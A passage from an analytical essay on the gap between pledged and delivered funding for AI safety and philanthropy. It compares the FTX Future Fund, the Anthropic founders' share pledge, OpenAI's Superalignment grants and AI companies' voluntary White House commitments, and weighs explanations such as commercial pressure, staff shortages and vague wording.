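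In early November, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the exchange couldn't pay them because it had let Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, use their deposits. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In their resignation letter, they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

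The $160 million was the total awarded, so it doesn't show how much recipients had been paid when the money stopped. Some grants in Bankman-Fried's wider philanthropy ran over several years. The news organisation ProPublica was expecting instalments in April 2023 and April 2024 from a related foundation, Building a Stronger Future, which paused them while it assessed its finances. ABI, an association of bankruptcy professionals, summarised a Reuters report that some university researchers never got the money the Future Fund had promised them, while others were trying to repay grants before a court could order them to.

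Recipients who had been paid risked having to return the money. Under bankruptcy law, the people managing a bankrupt company's estate can sue to recover payments from the two years before the filing if the company meant to defraud its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return. A research grant is hard to defend on the second ground because the donor normally gets nothing back that creditors could sell. The Future Fund was less than nine months old when FTX collapsed, so every grant it had paid fell within the two years. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* described recipients who had their money in the spring of 2023 but feared having to return it.

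Some recipients of FTX money returned it. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, said within weeks of FTX's collapse that it would give back a $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of several effective altruism organisations, agreed to pay the FTX estate about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. In 2023 the estate sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million in payments.

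Because of these repayments, the amount delivered, D(t), can fall as well as rise. A laboratory can spend a grant on a year's salaries for new staff and then owe the money to the donor's creditors, which leaves it worse off than if it had never received the grant.

The estate recovered much more than most people expected. Part of the money came from a stake in Anthropic that Bankman-Fried's companies bought for about $500 million and the estate sold in 2024 for roughly $1.3 billion. FTX's customers were due the dollar value of their accounts at the time of the bankruptcy, plus interest. The Future Fund did not resume grantmaking, because the estate had to pay creditors before any money could go to gifts.

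The FTX case is conclusive evidence of one gap between pledged and delivered funding, but weak evidence of how common such gaps are, since few large donors are running a fraud. The case also overlaps with the lack of outside audit. An auditor who checked only the Future Fund's grants in the summer of 2022 would probably have found nothing alarming. To foresee the collapse, the auditor would have needed to examine FTX itself.

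### Vitalik Buterin's tokens

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave away wealth that looked even less secure. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him about half of all its coins as a publicity stunt. In 2021 he donated many of them to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and other catastrophic risks. The institute's headline figure for the gift is about $665 million.

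Nobody could have sold that many coins at once at close to the quoted price. The price also fell by around 80% between its peak in May and late June, then passed the old peak in October, so the proceeds depended heavily on when the institute sold. The institute seems to have raised several hundred million dollars. The exact amount is hard to establish from its tax return, because charities record donated assets at their value on the day of the gift. An Indian Covid relief fund received another batch worth about $1 billion on paper and ended up with less than half of that.

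Buterin delivered his whole gift. He gave the institute the coins rather than promising a sum in dollars, so it could decide when to sell, and a later fall in his fortune couldn't affect the gift. The Future Fund's grantees, by contrast, had to trust that Bankman-Fried would still be rich when each instalment was due.

The money reached researchers much more slowly. In July 2021 the institute announced a multi-year grants programme worth $25 million, less than 4% of the headline value. Politico reported in 2024 that at the end of 2022 the institute had moved $368 million to related organisations run by the same people. Volatile wealth can't explain this delay, because the institute had already sold the coins, but an organisation used to a budget of a few million dollars has good reasons not to spend hundreds of millions in a hurry.

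### Anthropic's founders

Anthropic's seven founders have made the largest personal pledge connected with AI. Dario Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that they had all promised to donate "80% of our wealth" (NDTV). Forbes put each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion at the time, according to Fortune (2026), which would make the pledge worth around $21 billion in total.

By October the founders' wording was narrower. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, quotes the company's filing for its stock market listing, in which the founders pledge 80% of their "personal equity in Anthropic". Dario and Daniela Amodei had both sold shares in a tender offer in April, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. The cash from that sale is part of their wealth but is no longer equity in Anthropic, so a strict reader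 of the filing could exclude it from the pledge. The founders may not have intended the new wording to change what they had pledged.

The founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledge covers about 1.35 billion. The table values those shares at prices reported by Protos and by Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. It does not adjust for changes in the founders' holdings over time.

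| Date | Price per share | Value of 1.35 billion shares |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, private funding round | $5.61 | $8 billion |
| September 2025, private funding round | $14.10 | $19 billion |
| February 2026, private funding round | $25.91 | $35 billion |
| May 2026, private funding round | $58.90 | $80 billion |
| 18 November 2026, listing price | $83.00 | $112 billion |
| 19 November 2026, first day's close | $97.17 | $131 billion |
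| 23 November 2026, close | $87.64 | $118 billion |

The paper value fell by about $13 billion in the first two trading days after the debut, though nobody had broken a promise. A charity that hired staff based on the 19 November figure would be relying on money that no one had offered it.

The listing gave the founders a market for their shares, but a lock-up restricts sales for up to 365 days from 18 November 2026. It could end sooner, after the company reports its results for the third quarter of 2027, and the founders may be able to sell part of their holdings after about 180 days. Until then, the lock-up is a good excuse for not selling shares to fund grants, but a weaker one for not naming recipients or publishing a schedule, which the founders could do today.

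The filing also calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided on timing, amounts or recipients. This language means nobody could sue them for backing out. It isn't evidence that they plan to, because lawyers have to warn investors about anything uncertain.

Anthropic's founders have little need to hold on to their shares to keep control of the company, as founders often do. Sataua explains that they vote together through a special controlling share, and that each stays in the arrangement by keeping at least 2% of the shares he or she held at the listing. A founder could therefore give away 98% and still have a say in how to vote that share. If the founders haven't given much by the end of 2027, neither the lock-up nor fear of losing control will explain it.

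### Anthropic's staff and its own fund

Anthropic's employees have gone further than its founders in handing over shares, partly because the company matches their donations. It adds up to three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees, and one for each share donated by staff whose job offers came on or after 17 May 2024. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that about half of the staff take part.

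Protos found evidence of a large transfer in the filing. Employees donated shares in August 2026, and in October Anthropic matched them with about 28 million non-voting shares, which it valued at $2 billion. The company gives one to three shares for each share donated, so the employees must have given between 9 and 28 million. At the same price per share, the combined gifts come to between $2.7 billion and $4 billion.

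These are real gifts, so they are much better evidence than the founders' statement, but they may not have reached anyone who does research. Canelakes points out that donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement, so shares in them could take even longer to reach working charities. Most shareholders also face a lock-up of up to 180 days, which could last until mid-May 2027. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story, many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring.

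TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in shares, which would lead the company to contribute another $53 billion. Both figures are based on a price of about $95 a share. Four days later the price had fallen, so both were too high.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into its Public Benefit Fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the fund as a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. The shares are therefore still inside the business, and by a strict definition none of the money has been delivered. The board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, but Anthropic has published no timetable for paying anything out.

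The largest uncertainty for AI safety researchers is whether these pledges are meant for them. Anthropic's main example of how it might use the fund is helping workers who lose out because of AI, and it says it keeps its safety research inside the company. In his January essay, Amodei tied the founders' promise to the concentration of wealth. Employees can choose their own causes, and the Associated Press story mentions global health and animal welfare groups among those hoping for money. Some of the money will very likely go to AI safety, but nobody has pledged a sum or a share to it, so nobody can calculate a delivery gap.

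### Humanity AI

Foundations with endowments built up over decades don't have to wait for a company to go public before they can give. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten such foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, offers a comparison. In October 2025 it pledged $500 million over five years for work on how AI affects democracy, education, culture, jobs and security.

*Humanity AI's First $18M* (Griffin, 2026), an article on the blog of a company that sells grant-writing software, describes the first $18.1 million, which the coalition announced in May 2026. That total seems to include $10 million set aside for an open call that had not yet begun. The article mentions twelve grants of $500,000 but names only ten recipients. Those ten grants, a $3 million grant to the research group Data & Society, and the $10 million add up to $18 million, almost exactly the announced total.

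So only about $8 million had named recipients after seven months. At an even pace, the coalition would have awarded about $58 million by then. It never promised an even pace, and its members may also count grants they make separately toward the $500 million, so the pledge isn't necessarily late. But the slow start probably wasn't caused by donors holding assets they couldn't sell. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, which administers the joint fund, still had to hire an executive director to run it, and ten foundations had to agree on what to support.

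Humanity AI would not have filled much of the gap in technical safety research even if it had made its grants as quickly as possible. According to Griffin, none of the first grants funded research on aligning AI systems, and nothing in the coalition's plans suggested that later grants would.

### The Giving Pledge

The best evidence on how often very rich people deliver on a general promise comes from the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started in 2010. Signatories promise to give more than half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. Like the promise of Anthropic's founders, the pledge is a moral commitment without legal force.

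The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning research group in Washington, followed the 57 American individuals and couples who signed the Giving Pledge in its first year. Its report *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025) found that the 32 who were still billionaires had become nearly four times as rich, before adjusting for inflation. Laura and John Arnold were the only living couple among the original signatories who had given away half their wealth. Of the 22 American signatories who had died, eight had met the pledge.

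The report also estimated that the original signatories had given about $206 billion, roughly 80% of it to private foundations, often their own. A foundation can hold money for a very long time. If it earns 7% a year on its assets and pays out 5%, working charities receive about $26 million of a $100 million gift in the first five years, and the foundation still has more than $100 million at the end.

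Defenders of the Giving Pledge have fair objections. Living signatories aren't in default, because they can still give the money in their wills. The researchers relied on public records and could have missed anonymous gifts. The institute also campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, so it has an interest in showing that voluntary giving falls short. These objections do little to defend the record of signatories who died without meeting the pledge, unless the researchers missed much of their giving.

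Most of the original signatories could sell shares long before 2025, so illiquid wealth can't explain much of this record. The amount a donor must give to meet a pledge of half their wealth rises as their fortune grows, and a donor who expects the shares to keep rising can always argue that charities will get more by waiting. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects donors who made their money in AI to give sooner, because they see both its danger and its promise as urgent.

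### Which of these gaps close with time

A lock-up ends on a known date, so a gap it causes should start to close soon afterwards. The first test of this will come in the summer of 2027 for Anthropic's employees and at the end of that year for the founders.

When a donor's assets have fallen in price, waiting for them to recover may or may not help. Coefficient Giving tentatively planned to give $500 million in 2022 to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, but cut this to $350 million after the stock market fell. It has since grown its giving well beyond that level. But researchers whose grants are cut may not be able to wait for funding to recover, because they have to find other jobs.

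AI safety is unusually exposed to such a fall because much of its potential funding is in shares of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's assets are mostly OpenAI equity, and Coefficient's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic who have moved their stake into a nonprofit. If AI shares crashed, several of the field's largest funders would become poorer at the same time.

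One reason to keep the shares anyway is that they should be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety research would be most urgent. But a serious accident, or strict new rules after one, could lower their value just as governments and companies wanted more safety work. Foundations can reduce this risk by selling some shares early and keeping enough cash to cover every award they have already made. Grantees would then miss out on any later growth in the value of those shares, but they would know that their second and third instalments were safe.

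Waiting doesn't close a gap caused by fraud, though it gives courts time to decide who bears the loss. It also doesn't help when a donor is free to sell but hasn't decided to give. Until a lock-up ends, outsiders can't tell a founder who is waiting to sell from one who will never get round to giving.

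## Which explanation fits which funder

An unpaid pledge looks much the same from the outside whether the donor is waiting for a lock-up to end, is short of staff or is quietly backing out. Telling these explanations apart requires finding where their predictions differ.

| Explanation | Where the money stops | What researchers see | Does delivery follow public attention? | Do precise or audited pledges do better? |
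|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | company budget | refused requests | only if attention threatens sales or staff | somewhat, because refusing becomes embarrassing |
| Fading attention or a change of government | treasury or legislature | a programme that never opens or closes early | yes, or it changes after elections | a little |
| Too few people | between the call and the award | unfilled calls, or long queues for a decision | no | no |
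| Vague wording | wherever the terms are loosest | refusals that break no clear promise | no | precise ones do, and audits help only if the terms are clear |
| No enforcement or audit | wherever paying starts to hurt | delay without explanation | yes, because publicity does the auditor's job | audited and binding ones do |
| Donor's wealth | sale of the donor's assets | awards that stay unpaid | no, it follows asset prices | very little |

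A funder's refusal to release pledged money is consistent with commercial pressure, but a vaguely worded pledge also makes refusing easier, so a refusal alone is weak evidence for either explanation. A funding call that goes unfilled is stronger evidence, because only a shortage of people predicts it.

### Withheld or unusable

A funder withheld a pledged resource if someone who was ready to use it asked for it and didn't get it, as happened to OpenAI's Superalignment researchers. In a grant programme, the equivalent is a project that reviewers have approved but nobody has the money to fund.

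The Alignment Project seems to have had vetted projects that it lacked the money to fund. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's £5.6 million increased the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" the programme could support, and did not create a new selection process. At the average award of about £450,000, the money would pay for roughly 12 more projects. OpenAI has an interest in describing its gift as useful, but the claim is consistent with the programme's large number of applicants.

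This shows that the field could have used a few million pounds more, but it is weak evidence about whether the field could use billions. A foundation with $25 billion may not find enough projects to fund, even while researchers lack money for projects they could start immediately.

### OpenAI's $10 million in cash grants

In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning AI systems more capable than people. The grants were part of its Superalignment project, and the announcement lists Leike and Sutskever among its contributors. OpenAI made both pledges within six months, for the same kind of research. If its general attitude to safety decided what it delivered, the outside researchers should have fared about as badly as the team.

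OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered between $100,000 and $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half for living costs and half for compute and research. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline. Granted AI, a grants listing, gives the deadline as 18 February 2024, so answers were due by mid-March.

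OpenAI did not provide all of the money. It launched the programme with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation.

Much of the money appears in the nonprofit's 2024 tax return, where OpenAI listed 14 "Superalignment Research Grants" to 13 American institutions, totaling $4,927,000. The smallest was $102,000, to the University of Michigan, and the largest were $950,000 each, to Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. The nonprofit reported no grants still payable at the end of the year, so the institutions had probably received these sums. With the $1 million for the AI Safety Fund and $333,333 for the Center for AI Safety, about $6.3 million of the nonprofit's $7.6 million in grants that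 year went to safety. That is over three times what the Meridian and Berkeley grants alone would suggest.

The documented payments total 49% of the $10 million. The nonprofit had the means to pay the rest, since it ended 2024 with $14.1 million in cash. But its 2025 grants outside the community fund seem to have totaled at most $1 million. If so, it had paid no more than about $6 million of the $10 million by the end of that year.

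Someone else may have paid the remainder. Schmidt could have sent his share directly to researchers, or OpenAI's for-profit companies could have contributed. OpenAI said in the nonprofit's 2023 return that those companies had provided over $15 million in grants and software credits to outside organisations. The 2024 return lists no grants to individuals or to anyone abroad, so if the programme funded any, someone else paid them. Because OpenAI does not seem to have published the total it awarded, the delivery gap could be anything from zero to about $5.1 million.

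The grants may have cost OpenAI very little. Donations to the nonprofit rose from $1,611 in 2022 to $5,023,159 in 2023, and the public return omits the donor's name. If $5 million of that was Schmidt's half of the programme, it would have covered all 14 grants, with about $73,000 left over.

| | Compute for OpenAI's own team | Cash for outside researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | July 2023 | December 2023 |
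| Value | possibly over $1 billion | $10 million, shared with Schmidt |
| Terms | a percentage with no agreed unit or schedule | a sum, a range of grant sizes and a date for answers |
| Cost to other teams | chips they wanted | almost none |
| Known delivery | reportedly 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute | at least $4.9 million |

The contrast counts against the explanations that OpenAI would not support alignment research at all or that the research was too immature to use resources. It also fits the commercial explanation, because OpenAI could help outsiders buy compute without giving up its own. Students could spend their fellowship money on chips from any provider.

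But the two pledges differ in so many ways that nearly every explanation could account for their different outcomes. The cash pledge was less than a hundredth the size of the other, if the $1 billion estimate is right, and its terms were clearer. Its recipients were institutions that could sign grant agreements, and a wealthy partner might have noticed if no grants went out. Opportunity cost still seems the most likely explanation, mainly because executives were refusing requests for chips in particular. A fairer test would be a pledge of $10 million worth of OpenAI's own chips to the same universities by a fixed date.

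### Sixteen companies' promises to the White House

A comparison across many companies exists for promises about conduct. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on how well they kept them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, making 480 decisions each. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole group settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

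The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Testing models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
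| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. That score is 17% in the paper's abstract but 23% in its results. The difference seems to come from the data company Palantir, which gets zero in one place and full marks in the other. The highest score, 92%, is less impressive than it looks because companies that don't make audio or images passed automatically.

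Only one indicator, "Empower trust and safety teams", comes close to measuring whether a company gives its safety staff enough resources. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had either adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI failed, despite coming first overall. By contrast, 12 of the 16 companies passed "Advance AI safety research", a promise that doesn't specify an amount.

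### Vagueness as cause or symptom

All 16 companies that made the White House commitments signed nearly the same text, so differences in wording can't explain why OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. Most of that range must come from differences between the companies, such as their size, their products or how much they publish. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%.

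On the face of it, the same companies kept a vague promise better than a fairly definite one. Their commitment to pay rewards for reported flaws scored 34%, while their commitment to research societal risks, which includes phrases as loose as "protecting children", scored 55%.

That conclusion would be a mistake, because companies could get credit for the vaguer promise more easily. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did things that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point on protecting children for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study is therefore poor evidence on whether loose wording makes failure more common, though it is good evidence that such wording makes failure harder to establish.

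When a pledger writes the text alone, vague wording is probably more often a symptom of the pledger's doubts than a cause of non-delivery, since a pledger with doubts can choose loose terms. Vague wording becomes a cause when recipients have to use the text to bargain for what they were promised, as OpenAI's safety researchers did at each budget review. Even a precise number might not have been enough for them, as the record of the 0.7% aid target suggests.

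### What disclosure misses

Judging a company by its public disclosures can make its record look worse than it is. Seven of the eight commitments did not oblige companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. A score of zero therefore means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the company may still have acted.

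Disclosure can also make a company look better than it is, because the company chooses what to publish. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and leaks to treat every company alike, so Fortune's 2024 investigation of the missing compute could not have lowered OpenAI's score, even though it appeared before the cutoff. A list of actions also cannot show that a company took them because of its pledge, since the company may have planned them before it signed.

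The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index has similar limits. According to Axios, its reviewers relied largely on public material, and only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. The reviewers gave OpenAI a C overall. That need not conflict with the 83% OpenAI received from Wang and colleagues, because the reviewers judged whether companies' safety measures were good enough, and a company can keep modest promises while its safety measures remain inadequate.

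Neither project shows whether an audit raises delivery. Companies did relatively well on public reporting, the one commitment that required disclosure, but the study scored disclosure, which gave them an advantage on that commitment. Vaccine bonds have a better delivery record than most aid pledges, but the governments that signed them may have been unusually willing to pay. In a convincing test, auditors would check a random selection of one company's safety pledges and compare their delivery with that of the unchecked pledges. The company would have to know at the outset which pledges the auditors would check.

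### When late counts as failed

A pledge paid late still counts as delivered, but the research it funds may have lost value by then. If each year of delay makes a safety project 20% less useful because AI systems have changed, a $10 million grant that arrives three years late does as much good as about $5.1 million paid on time. Nobody knows the right percentage, but it should be higher for research on today's models than for mathematics that will apply to any system.

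It also matters whether the intended recipients can still receive the money or chips. The researchers who applied to the AI Safety Fund could presumably still use their grants when the money arrived late. The pledge to the Superalignment team has failed because the team was disbanded, even if OpenAI eventually gives the chips to somebody else.

How a gap changes over time can help identify its cause. A gap caused by a staff shortage should narrow as the funder hires. One caused by a lock-up should start to narrow after a known date. One caused by commercial pressure should widen as the company finds more profitable uses for its chips, unless an accident makes safety work more valuable to it. A government's gap is more likely to change abruptly, at an election or in a budget. These patterns can't be seen in a single figure for unpaid money, so regular reports would be useful even if nobody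 audited them.

### Companies, governments and philanthropies

Commercial pressure explains more of the known gaps between companies' pledges and what they delivered than any other factor, particularly when they promised compute. It is also the only explanation that predicts OpenAI's apparent pattern of giving money to outsiders while refusing chips to its own researchers.

Of the gaps at companies, the AI Safety Fund is the one that commercial pressure explains least well. A little over $10 million was a trivial expense for its corporate backers and didn't divert chips from their products, so slow administration is a much better explanation. Soon after listing its shares, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model. That decision also fits poorly with the commercial explanation, although Anthropic had not pledged the delay beforehand.

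For governments, the best explanation is that ministers announce money nobody has budgeted, and their successors feel no duty to find it. The cancelled British supercomputer fits this well if Labour's account of the missing money is right. Loss of public interest has less support as an explanation, since the American testing centre's budget stayed at $10 million while interest rose and fell.

The change-of-government explanation fits the British AI Security Institute worst, because the institute kept a large budget through a change of government and name. It also can't explain why governments of left and right have missed the 0.7% aid target. Weak enforcement and more popular uses for the money are likelier reasons. Any conclusion about governments in general is tentative, since the AI cases come from only two countries and only the supercomputer is a clear case of undelivered funding.

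Among philanthropies, a shortage of people to find and judge projects seems to explain most of the slow starts. Inside Philanthropy described the OpenAI Foundation as still hiring staff to run its programmes while it was finalising its resilience grants. The shortage was easing by late 2026, when the foundation had approved a billion dollars. The health and community grants would leave $715 million of that for AI resilience, but the same article also reports an initial $250 million for economic programmes. If all of that $250 million belongs to the approved billion, AI resilience received at most about $465 million.

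A staffing shortage fits the FTX Future Fund least well, because the fund had enough people but lost its money. It also can't explain why the OpenAI Foundation has published no schedule for its $25 billion, since the foundation could publish one without evaluating any proposals.

### Leaked failures and quiet successes

These comparisons rest on publicly known cases, which are not a fair sample. The Superalignment team's shortage became public because senior researchers resigned and others spoke to reporters. FTX's failure ended in bankruptcy court. If a company had quietly given its safety team all the chips it had promised, nobody would have had much reason to leak the figures.

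OpenAI's cash grants are a partial success of this kind, and most of the evidence for them is in a tax return. Observer's account of the foundation's earlier giving mentioned only one of the 14 grants. Even a pledge a funder is visibly keeping may get a cool reception. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) described the community awards as OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment so far, but a small fraction of the foundation's roughly $130 billion.

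If the public hears about a larger share of broken pledges than kept ones, the failure rate will look higher than it is. Suppose funders make 20 pledges, keep 14 and break six. If the public hears about 80% of the broken pledges and 10% of the kept ones, it will hear of 4.8 failures and 1.4 successes on average. The failure rate will look like 77%, when it is really 30%. An auditor who checked all 20 would find about one more failure than the public knew about, but would also find that most pledges had been kept.

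The public record can also understate failures, because funders advertise their successes and a failure with no angry witness may never come out. A researcher whose company refuses a request for chips knows who refused it and can tell a journalist. But when a foundation never opens a call for proposals, the people it would have funded don't know they would have been funded, so the foundation can blame a shortage of good projects without anyone contradicting it. Commercial pressure may therefore look more important than it is among companies, as may a shortage of people among philanthropies.

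Researchers can avoid this problem by listing pledges when funders make them and following every one. Wang and colleagues did roughly that by scoring every company that signed the White House commitments. Their sample is much fairer than a collection of scandals, but their evidence about each company is weaker than Fortune's evidence about OpenAI. Nobody seems to have done the same for pledges of money, compute or staff.

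### Several causes on one pledge

More than one explanation can apply to the same pledge, because a pledge can fail for different reasons at different stages. Suppose a company promises $100 million over a year for outside safety research but never defines "safety research".

| Stage of the invented pledge | Money left | Cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | $100 million | |
| The company counts $20 million of grants it was already making | $80 million | vague wording |
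| Managers move $30 million to a product launch | $50 million | commercial pressure |
| Two grantmakers can each handle only $20 million | $40 million | too few people |
| The share price falls and the company cancels the last instalments | $30 million | loss of wealth |

Commercial pressure accounts for the largest part of the shortfall here, but removing it alone would not help the researchers, because the two grantmakers could still award only $40 million of the full $80 million. Hiring a third grantmaker without restoring the budget would raise awards only to $50 million, the entire reduced budget. Critics who blame the company's priorities and managers who blame a lack of staff would both be partly right.

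The missing audit has no row of its own because it doesn't directly remove any money. Without an audit, the company can add the old grants to the reduced budget and report $70 million as spent, even though researchers have received only $30 million of new money. An auditor who arrived after the managers' decision could expose the $30 million cut while there was still time to reverse it. If the audit came only at the end of the year, the best applicants might already have taken other jobs, and the company could cite their absence as a reason to pledge less next time.
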